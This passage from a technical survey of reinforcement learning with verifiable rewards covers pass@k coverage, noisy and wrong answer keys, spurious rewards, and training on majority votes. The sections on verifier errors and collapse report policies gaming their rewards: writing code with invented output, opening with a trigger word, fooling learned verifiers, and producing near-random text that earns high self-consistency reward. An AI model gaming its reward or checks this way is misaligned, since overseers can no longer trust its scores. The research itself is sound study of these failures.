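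Programming largely avoids the problem of guessing, because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves there as in mathematics, so guessing can't be the whole explanation for them. But Wen and colleagues found the opposite with other models. With up to 1,024 samples, AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the distilled model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems. Skywork-OR1-7B, which started from the same model, also kept its lead on the one version where they tested it. All of its advantage at large $k$ came from medium and hard problems, since it and the distilled model both solved nearly all the easy ones.

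The starting point alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested, DeepCoder-14B, also began from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models also differed in size and training recipe. At least in programming, the outcome seems to depend on how the developers trained the model, and neither result holds for reinforcement learning in general.

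### What zero successes can establish

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. The chance of no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which that chance is still at least 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Attempts without success | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
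| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A problem that the base model failed 128 times could therefore still have a success rate of 2%. At the 2.3% limit, a group of 16 training samples would contain a success about 31% of the time, which is often enough for ordinary GRPO to learn from. Solving such a problem after training is not evidence of an ability that the base model lacked. Similarly, a problem that the model seems to have lost the ability to solve after training may still be solvable, because the trained model's measured success rate of zero is also only an estimate.

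Pooling attempts across problems gives a tighter limit, but only on the average success rate. Sun and colleagues' starting model probably solved the Manufactoria problems less than once in 4,000 attempts on average, but it could still have solved one of the 100 problems 2% of the time.

A single success is almost as hard to interpret. One success in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. During training, the model would soon succeed again at the highest of these rates but would probably never succeed at the lowest.

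### Benchmark size, sampling settings and contamination

Taking more samples per problem doesn't make up for having few problems. Each AIME exam has 15 problems and there are two exams a year, so in a full year's set of 30, one problem counts for 3.3 percentage points. On AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues' trained model lost four problems that the base model had solved and gained none. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would go in the same direction 12.5% of the time. In their list of programming tasks, training lost four problems and gained one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 37.5% of the time. The argument that training shrinks coverage therefore depends on larger tests such as Minerva and on the same pattern appearing across models.

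Temperature matters because it affects the two models differently. Yue and colleagues report that the base model got worse above 1.0, as its output became less coherent, while the trained model changed little. The trained model's output is also less varied at the same temperature. On AMC 2023, its entropy was 0.22 at a temperature of 0.6, and they had to raise the temperature to 0.9 to match the base model's 0.47. A fair comparison gives each model its best temperature at each $k$. Their entropy-matched comparison partly does this, and the base model still led.

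The limit on answer length can have a much larger effect. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised it from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens for two Qwen3.5 models that reason at length, pass@64 on AIME 2026 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. Most of the runs under the lower limit had stopped before giving an answer. A tight limit can therefore make a model that writes long solutions appear to have lost coverage. It can also make a base model look unable to solve a problem that it could solve with more tokens, which was the main doubt about the string-shrinking experiment in the previous section.

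Contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data, tends to help the base model at large $k$. A model that has seen a solution may recall it once in several hundred attempts, even if it can't solve the problem itself. Wen and colleagues found their largest gap on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended. They suggest that contamination may explain the smaller gaps on older tests, but without access to the training data they couldn't tell whether the base model had recalled solutions or the problems were easy.

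### Whether reinforcement learning has to lose coverage

Training usually maximizes the average success rate over the training problems, so a gain on one problem can offset a loss on another. In the earlier two-problem example, the average rose from 0.16 to 0.45 even though the model could no longer solve the second problem at all.

Maximum likelihood, the standard objective in supervised learning, would reject that exchange. Here it means maximizing the average logarithm of the success rate, which falls without limit as any success rate approaches zero. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, show that this objective is closely related to pass@k. For a problem with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$. Dividing by $k$ and adding up over every $k$ gives a geometric series:

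$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\nabla\,\text{pass@}k=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p=\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\nabla\log p$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the gradient of pass@1. The later terms matter most when successes are rare. The next table shows how heavily each objective weights a problem, compared with maximizing the success rate $p$. The GRPO column assumes very large groups, where dividing by the standard deviation gives a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

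| Success rate | Average success | GRPO | Pass@16 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10 | about 0 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | about 0 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 14 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 32 | 16 | 1,000 |

GRPO gives equal weight to a problem that the model solves 99% of the time and one that it solves 1% of the time, whereas the log-likelihood gives the second about 100 times as much weight. If the model trained on a single problem, the weight would affect only the speed of learning. But all problems share the model's parameters, so when their updates conflict, the weights determine which problem the model improves on.

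Tajwar and colleagues implement this by changing one line of the usual algorithm. Their method, MaxRL, still subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, but then divides by that mean instead of the standard deviation. A single success in a group of 16 then has an advantage of 15, compared with about 3.9 under GRPO. When half the answers are right, both methods give a correct answer an advantage of 1. With $N$ samples per problem, the average update includes the terms of the series up to $k=N$, so the weight can't exceed $N$. Drawing more samples therefore brings the objective closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning more samples only make the estimate less noisy.

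### Training for coverage

Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem. They tested both models on AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME with up to 4,096 samples per problem, and on MATH-500 and Minerva with up to 512. GRPO lost coverage at large $k$, as in earlier work. MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and test, and it matched or beat GRPO on a single attempt.

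In a harsher test, they trained a 360-million-parameter model for 50 passes over GSM8K. GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, soon reached their best pass@1, and their pass@k then fell far below the base model's. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them on pass@1 after about 30 passes, and its pass@k stayed above the base model's for much of the run. All three runs used the same data and starting model, so the loss of coverage came from the training objective and not from reinforcement learning as such.

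Other methods optimize pass@k directly by rewarding a set of samples for its best member. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), this kept the model's answers varied and led it to solve more problems. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) builds on work that applies the same idea to rewards that can take any value, and proposes a correction to make training more stable.

These methods can protect rare successes, but they can't create the first one, because the update is zero if every sample in a group fails, whatever weight the objective would have given a success. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems that it had almost never solved in up to 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Optimizing pass@k did not make more of them solvable, and larger values of $k$ did worse than ordinary training. Rewarding more random output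 didn't help either.

In their experiments, adding easier problems to the training set sped up progress at first, but performance levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. Prakash and Buvanesh had succeeded with easier examples on a graph search problem, where the easy and hard versions are solved by the same procedure. General mathematics problems have less in common, so practice on one may do little for another. In a small experiment with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem interfered less than an unrelated one, but learning was still slower than with the hard problem alone.

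Showing the model the opening of a human-written solution and asking it to continue did help. After training on problems with and without such openings, the model solved 10% more of the hard problems than it did after ordinary training. On two recent sets of contest problems, pass@1 reached as much as 58%, compared with 48% for the starting model, and pass@16 reached 83%, compared with 77%. The model was never trained to reproduce the human text, but the openings still gave it information that a reward for right answers does not contain. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the value of a hint than about how much the reward alone can improve a model.

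MaxRL's extra weight on rare successes can also reinforce lucky guesses. A lucky guess that is the only correct answer in its group gets the same advantage of 15. All of MaxRL's mathematics results are scored by final answer, so some of the added coverage could come from better guessing. Programming problems with thorough tests would be a good way to check.

### What would settle the question

The reweighting view is better tested on problems that the base model solves too rarely for training to have found a solution. A higher pass@k would not by itself refute the view, and lower coverage after GRPO does not prove it, since a different objective can avoid most of that loss of coverage.

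In the Qwen3 experiment, 1,000 training steps with 256 problems per step and 16 samples per problem produced about 4.1 million answers, or about 80 for each training problem. With 80 attempts, a problem with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have less than a 1% chance of being solved even once. If the trained model solved most new problems of that difficulty on half its attempts, it could hardly have done so by repeating whole solutions it had already found, so it must have learned something from other problems that carried over.

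Such a result would count in favour of new abilities only if the base model failed at least 10,000 times on each problem, with a generous length limit and its best temperature. The problems should be newer than the training data and numerous enough that a few lucky cases can't decide the outcome. A program should be able to check their solutions in full, as it can with code or formal proofs. Yue and colleagues' view would gain support if the base model, given that many attempts, found sound solutions to nearly every problem the trained model could solve, even when the trained model's objective had been designed to preserve coverage.

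Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions, but the starting model had only 128 attempts at each problem.

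## Whether errors in the reward cancel or accumulate

Training averages out a grader's errors only if they are independent from one grading to the next. A wrong entry in an answer key causes the same error every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang criticize experiments that flip rewards at random because the programs that grade most RLVR runs always give the same verdict on the same answer.

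### One question with a wrong key

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, but the answer key lists 15. The model answers 12 half the time, 15 a quarter of the time, and something else the rest of the time. In a typical group of eight answers, two match the key and each get an advantage of +1.73. The other six, including four correct ones, each get −0.58.

The verifier accepts none of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so its $J$ on this question is −0.5. As 15 replaces the other wrong answers, $J$ falls to −1. If one compares only 12 and 15, $J$ is −1 from the start. More training raises the probability of 15 until the model gives no other answer. Correcting the key at that point wouldn't help, because all eight answers would be 15 and receive zero reward, which produces no update.

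Suppose an answer key to 100 questions has 20 wrong entries. $J$ is then 1 on 80 questions and negative on the other 20. A model that learned each question separately would end with 80 right, the same accuracy as the key. To do better, it has to learn something from the 80 correctly keyed questions that outweighs the wrong rewards on the other 20. If the grader instead misjudged a random 20% of answers, $J$ would be 0.6 on every question, and with enough training the model could get all 100 right.

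### Gains from wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported results in which the quality of the reward seemed almost irrelevant. They used several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
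| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers used as the key were the model's majority answers on questions where the majority was wrong. The coin toss has a $J$ of zero, so the theory of random errors predicts no systematic change.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a habit from pretraining. Before the training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training with coin-toss rewards, it wrote code in 95.6% of its answers. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, roughly half of the gain.

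Prompts can produce similar gains without any training. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15.0 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports a gain of 19.4 points from a prompt unrelated to the question. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains presented as better reasoning should at least exceed those from ordinary prompting.

It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habits. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping rule. With a common setting, an update stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a fifth. A token at 1% therefore stops at about 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%, so random rewards tend to favour what the model already does. When the researchers turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes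 this explanation and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the output is.

A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to locate the network layers that switch the model to recalling answers. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, rewards other than the correct answer changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

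Wrong and random rewards also did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues write in the 2026 version of their abstract that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Checking the wrong labels

Shao and colleagues had used the dataset described earlier, in which Zhu and Kang found correct answers among the supposedly wrong ones. To clean it, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a program and a GPT-5 judge to compare the labels with those lists. This removed 16.4% of the labels. They found no errors in a final sample of 100 of the judge's decisions.

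When trained on the rest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did no better than when rewarded for format alone. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than when trained on correct labels. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%, the average shortfall grew steadily from 1.5 points to 9.8.

These losses are compatible with the gains that Shao and colleagues reported, because the two papers use different baselines. If correct labels add 29 points and wrong ones add 9 fewer, the model still ends about 20 points above its start. The comparison with the format reward suggests that this gain comes from formatting and habits the model already had.

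The wrong labels were answers that the model already favoured, which probably limited the damage, since it rarely answered those questions correctly anyway. They also made rewards easier to earn, and the model's average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. Its output became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. A developer watching only the reward would have thought that training on wrong labels was going better than training on correct ones.

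Random whole numbers did more harm as labels than plausible wrong answers, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This is surprising because a model's answers will rarely match random numbers, and a group with no rewards produces no update. One possible reason is that the few rewards came from chance matches. A lone match in a group gets a very large advantage, so these matches may have supplied almost all of the training signal.

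Training on correct labels raised coverage (pass@k) above the base model's, whereas training on wrong labels lowered it. As in the example with 12 and 15, training against a wrong answer key can remove the occasional right answers that pass@k counts. Wrong labels are therefore another possible cause of lost coverage, alongside interference between problems.

Zhu and Kang also tried five modified algorithms (Dr. GRPO, TIS, DAPO, SAPO and PGFC) with half of the labels wrong. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels.

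PGFC's failure is the most informative, because its designers built it for faulty verifiers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections based on the verifier's error rates. The simpler one replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

A correct answer then earns $(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})/J=1$ on average and a wrong one earns 0, as with a perfect verifier. The other version, PGFC, needs only the false negative rate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* takes a similar approach.

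Both of Cai and colleagues' corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every question. On a question with a wrong key, the formula changes the size of the rewards but keeps their order, so the key's answer, 15, still earns more than the correct answer, 12. PGFC didn't help even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true share of wrong labels, though it had done better on errors closer to its assumptions. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when a simulated verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats.

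Human errors led to similar losses. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, to turn questions into database queries. They trained each model once on the 600 original BIRD entries and once on the corrected versions. On a separately corrected test, the models trained on the original entries were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

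### Errors drawn afresh

Plesner and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion because they drew new errors each time a problem came up. When an error reverses the results for a whole group, as in their main experiment, that visit is as bad as one with a wrong answer key. But if each visit has a 30% chance of being reversed, reversed visits outnumber correct ones for only about 10% of problems visited nine times, while a wrong answer key is wrong on all nine visits.

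Average scores stayed within 1 point of clean training for error rates up to 20%. The true losses could be larger, because there were few test problems and runs. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

They also compared four ways of applying errors at a rate of 10%. The table gives the best score each model reached, where 1 means passing every test.

| What each error reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
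|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test result for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that hit answers separately did more damage than errors shared by the whole group, although most settings had only one or two runs. Separate errors spoil more of the comparisons between answers. In groups of eight, a 10% error rate per answer affects at least one answer in 57% of groups, while whole-group errors at the same rate affect only 10% of groups. The model's protection here therefore comes from independence between visits, and independence within a group may even be a disadvantage.

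The theory also predicts that fresh errors only slow training down. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by adding false positives and false negatives to the reward for two small Qwen models on GSM8K. Drawing more answers per problem did not close the resulting gap in accuracy, which counts against the hope that more computing power can replace a better verifier. The experiment is a weaker test of the theory, because the theory predicts recovery after longer training, and drawing more answers per problem mainly makes each update more precise.

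### Errors that depend on the form of the answer

A mathematics verifier can also make mistakes when its answer key is correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but the verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. For example, a verifier may not recognize that 180 minutes equals 3 hours. The problem was worse with stronger models, which solved questions with more complicated answers.

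If these rejections were random, $J$ would be about 0.85, and training would be only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. Huang and colleagues found a larger effect. When they had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules had rejected, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and longer training didn't close the gap. The random case assumes that every correct answer has the same chance of acceptance, and that assumption fails. On some questions, the checker may reject every form of the correct answer that the model writes, so the model learns nothing from those questions.

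A model can get around a checker that rejects correct answers in one form by finding another form that the checker accepts. When Egashira and colleagues rejected all correct answers written in English, their model learned to answer in Chinese. False negatives of this kind mostly delayed learning.

False positives that depend on an answer's form are more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce them. When an answer to an arithmetic problem contained a chosen word, Egashira and colleagues rewarded it even if it was wrong. With correct rewards, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", it reached only 64.3%, because it learned to open its answers with the word and training stalled, as it had with the near misses described earlier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began to write code and invent the output. The verifier's error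 rate was low only at the start of the "python" run, so the assumption of fixed error rates failed here too.

Learned verifiers can have such weaknesses without anyone planting them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to recheck rejected answers, which raised the share of correct ones it recognized from 49% to 62%. But when this model was used in training, the policy learned to fool it and reached a best average score of only 55.6%, compared with 57.3% using the version without fine-tuning. In further tests, empty characters or garbled text could fool verifiers that write out their reasoning, while those that give a verdict directly were much harder to fool.

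Plesner and colleagues saw a similar decline when the verifier was a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted the results of unit tests. The policy's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the verifier's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the true score peaked at 0.871 and barely fell.

### Ending above the accuracy of the labels

With wrong keys, a model can beat its labels only if learning carries over from one question to another. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, estimate how much error this can overcome. They assume that the right answer to a mislabelled question starts out more likely than the wrong label. Early in training, it then gains ground as long as the share of wrong labels is below

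$$\rho_c=\frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c+G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages that come from correct and wrong labels, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly training on correctly labelled questions helps with the mislabelled ones. If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal, the limit is one third when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and one half when $\gamma$ is 1. If the model never gives the wrong labels as answers, they produce no advantage, so $G_n$ is zero and the limit rises to 100%.

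Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of wrong label on Qwen3-4B-Base, using 800 competition problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests. The model averaged 24.8% before reinforcement learning.

| Share of wrong labels | Wrong labels the model never gives | Wrong labels the model does give |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
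| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The model improved even when 70% of the labels were its own wrong answers, but at 90% it ended up worse than it started. These labels were less consistent than a real answer key because the researchers picked them from the model's latest answers during training.

The model became more accurate than its labels on the training questions. With half of the labels wrong, its majority answers were right on more than 60% of the questions, even within the mislabelled half. Accuracy then levelled off and became lower on the mislabelled questions than on the others. It passed 80% only after the researchers began replacing suspect labels with the model's majority answers.

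A key that is half wrong is easy to beat, however. Reaching 95% with a key that is 90% right would be more impressive, because the model would have to answer at least half of the mislabelled questions correctly. Plesner and colleagues' model, described earlier, also ended above the accuracy of its rewards, but the errors in those rewards were fresh each time.

How much errors in the reward affect a model depends on its earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* replaced correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models in mathematics, and Qwen models on graph problems that pretraining had probably covered less, got worse once 50% of the labels were corrupted. Llama's training reward was nearly as high however many labels were wrong, which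 suggests that it was memorizing them.

In Zhu and Kang's experiment, accuracy with only wrong labels peaked after about 200 steps and then declined, while accuracy with correct labels kept rising until about step 600. This timing is consistent with the model learning general improvements first and individual errors later. Stopping early may therefore preserve some of the general gains, but choosing when to stop requires some questions with trustworthy answers.

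## Whether a model can learn from its own majority vote

A majority vote among a model's own answers gives every question a label, so training doesn't need an answer key. But the vote is wrong mostly on questions where the model already favours a particular wrong answer, so rewarding the majority reinforces that mistake. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding majority answers still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 almost as much as rewarding correct ones.

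### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the questions that will later test it, without their answers. One round on one question has four steps:

1. Sample 64 answers from the current model.
2. Treat the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the samples, and give each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
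4. Update the model with GRPO.

When the question is repeated, the updated model votes again, so the label can change. The table shows single-attempt accuracy, in percent, before and after training on each test separately. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
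| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, not in thinking mode | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The two Qwen2.5-Math models gained almost nothing on GPQA. Both started close to 25%, the score that guessing would give on its four-option questions, so their votes contained little information.

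Zuo and colleagues compared the trained models with the starting model's majority vote and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the test questions with their true answers. On AMC, the 1.5B model's average single-sample score ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote score over 16 samples (maj@16). On MATH-500, the 7B model's learning curve when trained on votes stayed close to its curve when trained on true answers.

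The first result shows that a model can surpass the vote it started with. The model may not have surpassed the labels it was using at the end, because the vote that produced them also improved during training. After training, a vote among the 7B model's answers was still more accurate than a single answer.

### Getting past the first vote

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens under the KL-penalized objective when the same answer wins every vote on a question and each round starts from the latest version of the model. As with correct rewards, the best possible update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real update falls short of this, but if every update makes the majority answer more likely, its probability approaches 1. The model ends up always giving the answer that won the first vote, so its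 average accuracy equals that of the first vote. A model that finishes 20 points above the first vote must have changed its most frequent answer from wrong to right on many questions.

Zuo and colleagues' first explanation is that the labels improve as the model does. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested how much this matters by taking the base model's majority votes once, before training, and using them as labels throughout. The model did about as well as with labels updated during training, and training was more stable. Updating the labels is therefore not essential, and better labels may be more a result of the model's improvement than its cause.

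A second explanation is that learning carries over between questions. If the model gets better at algebra on questions where its vote is right, the right answer may overtake the wrong one on questions where its vote is wrong. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, training on one test also raised accuracy on the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual MATH-500 problems for two models. The initial vote had already got most of the problems that the trained models solved right, but both models also solved some that it had got wrong.

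He and colleagues removed this carry-over by training a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems, with a reward for confident answers. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

However, the model may be carrying over something other than mathematics. He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose. The model can hardly have learned much correct mathematics from those labels. It may have learned to finish its answers or to commit to those it already favoured.

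### Wrong labels that reject other wrong answers

Zuo and colleagues call their third explanation a "lucky hit". If the label is wrong, a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were. Its wrong answers were so varied that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the total.

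A high share of correct rewards doesn't mean the update goes in the right direction. Suppose 10 of 64 answers are correct, 12 share one wrong answer, and the other 42 are all different. For simplicity, the model trains on all 64.

| Answers | Number | Reward | Reward correct? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 0 | no | −0.48 |
| The most frequent wrong answer | 12 | 1 | no | +2.08 |
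| Other wrong answers | 42 | 0 | yes | −0.48 |

The reward is correct for 42 of the 64 answers, or 66%. But the vote accepts none of the 10 correct answers and 12 of the 54 wrong ones, so $J=0-12/54\approx-0.22$, and the update favours the wrong answer. The correct answer is also penalised more in total than any of the scattered answers, because it appears ten times and is penalised each time.

When the wrong answers are more scattered, more of the rewards are correct, but $J$ can't be positive while the label is wrong, because every correct answer gets a reward of 0. For example, with 2 correct answers, 4 that share a wrong answer and 58 scattered wrong ones, 91% of the rewards are correct and $J$ is about −0.06.

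Scattering weakens the harmful update. The advantages of the rewarded answers add up to about 25 in the first example and 15 in the second, compared with 32 on a question where half the answers match a correct label. Questions with correct labels can therefore outweigh those with wrong labels even when they are a minority, if what the model learns from them carries over to other questions. The lucky hits limit the damage from wrong labels, but the improvement has to come from something else.

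Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, checked every reward while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with majority-vote rewards. Reward accuracy was 94.7% at the start and 94.2% at the end. By the end, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers, which reinforce mistakes.

Their results also show that training on votes doesn't always work nearly as well as training on true answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended only about a point behind the same model trained on true answers, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell much further behind. It solved 67.0% of the MATH-500 problems with 32 attempts at each after training on votes, but averaged 83.7% with a single attempt after training on true answers.

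### How much of the gain is format and length

Zuo and colleagues cut off most models' answers at 3,072 tokens, and the starting models often wrote long answers. The next table shows their results from training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on MATH-500 problems of different difficulty levels.

| Difficulty | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
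| Level 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 tokens | 624 tokens |
| Level 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 tokens | 672 tokens |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 tokens | 985 tokens |

Before training, the model did almost as badly on the easiest problems as on the hardest, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was limiting it. Its answers averaged 2,339 tokens, so it probably reached the token limit before finishing many easy problems. Accuracy rose most where the answers shortened most. Zuo and colleagues take the smaller gains on hard problems as a sign that the model lacked the necessary knowledge, which could be true even if the token limit held it back on easy ones.

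In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a reward for format alone produced about half as much gain as majority votes did. Chandak and colleagues reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had measured their starting models with unsuitable prompts, answer parsing, temperatures or token limits. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in a proper evaluation.

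The gains are much smaller for a model that already answers in the right form. Wang, Wang and colleagues applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a version with further training, and its MATH-500 score rose from 73.2% to 77.9%. TTRL had raised the version without that training from 32.7% to 73.0%, roughly where the Instruct model started.

The comparison with the initial vote may also make the method look better than it is. The 1.5B model finished at 48.9% on AMC in Zuo and colleagues' main results. If they measured the initial vote under similar conditions, it scored less than 29%, about the same as a single sample. Voting usually scores much higher than a single sample, so the initial vote was a low baseline in this case.

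Format doesn't explain all of the gains. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The size of that gain is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems and the researchers sampled four answers to each.

### Collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes, using three datasets, and tested it on other contest problems. When the model trained on MATH or on past AIME problems, its best accuracy matched what it reached with true labels. When it trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy matched training with true labels at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when the model trained on MATH for more than two passes.

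The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Its reward jumped just as its accuracy fell, because samples that all agree earn the highest possible reward. Training with an answer key would give the same behaviour almost no reward.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five rewards that models derive from their own output, including measures of confidence that involve no vote. Changing the temperature, batch size, KL penalty or number of samples mostly changed when the collapse happened. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The type of failure varied with the reward. Rewarding high-probability answers made the answers ever shorter, while rewarding low entropy often led models to pad them with repeated tokens, which are easy to predict.

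Wrong labels seem to be the main cause of the collapse. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, repeated the training without any of the questions on which the vote was wrong, and accuracy remained stable. In the ordinary runs, the share of correct labels had been falling for some time before the collapse. The protection from lucky hits also disappears as the answers converge, because once a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all of its rewards are wrong.

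He and colleagues measured this with the model collapse step, the training step at which the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%. Among seven models, it ranged from 34 to 383. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels, with gains ranging from 0.4 to 17.1 points on AIME 2024. The measurement needs no labels and, with suitable settings, used less than a fifth of the tokens of a full training run.

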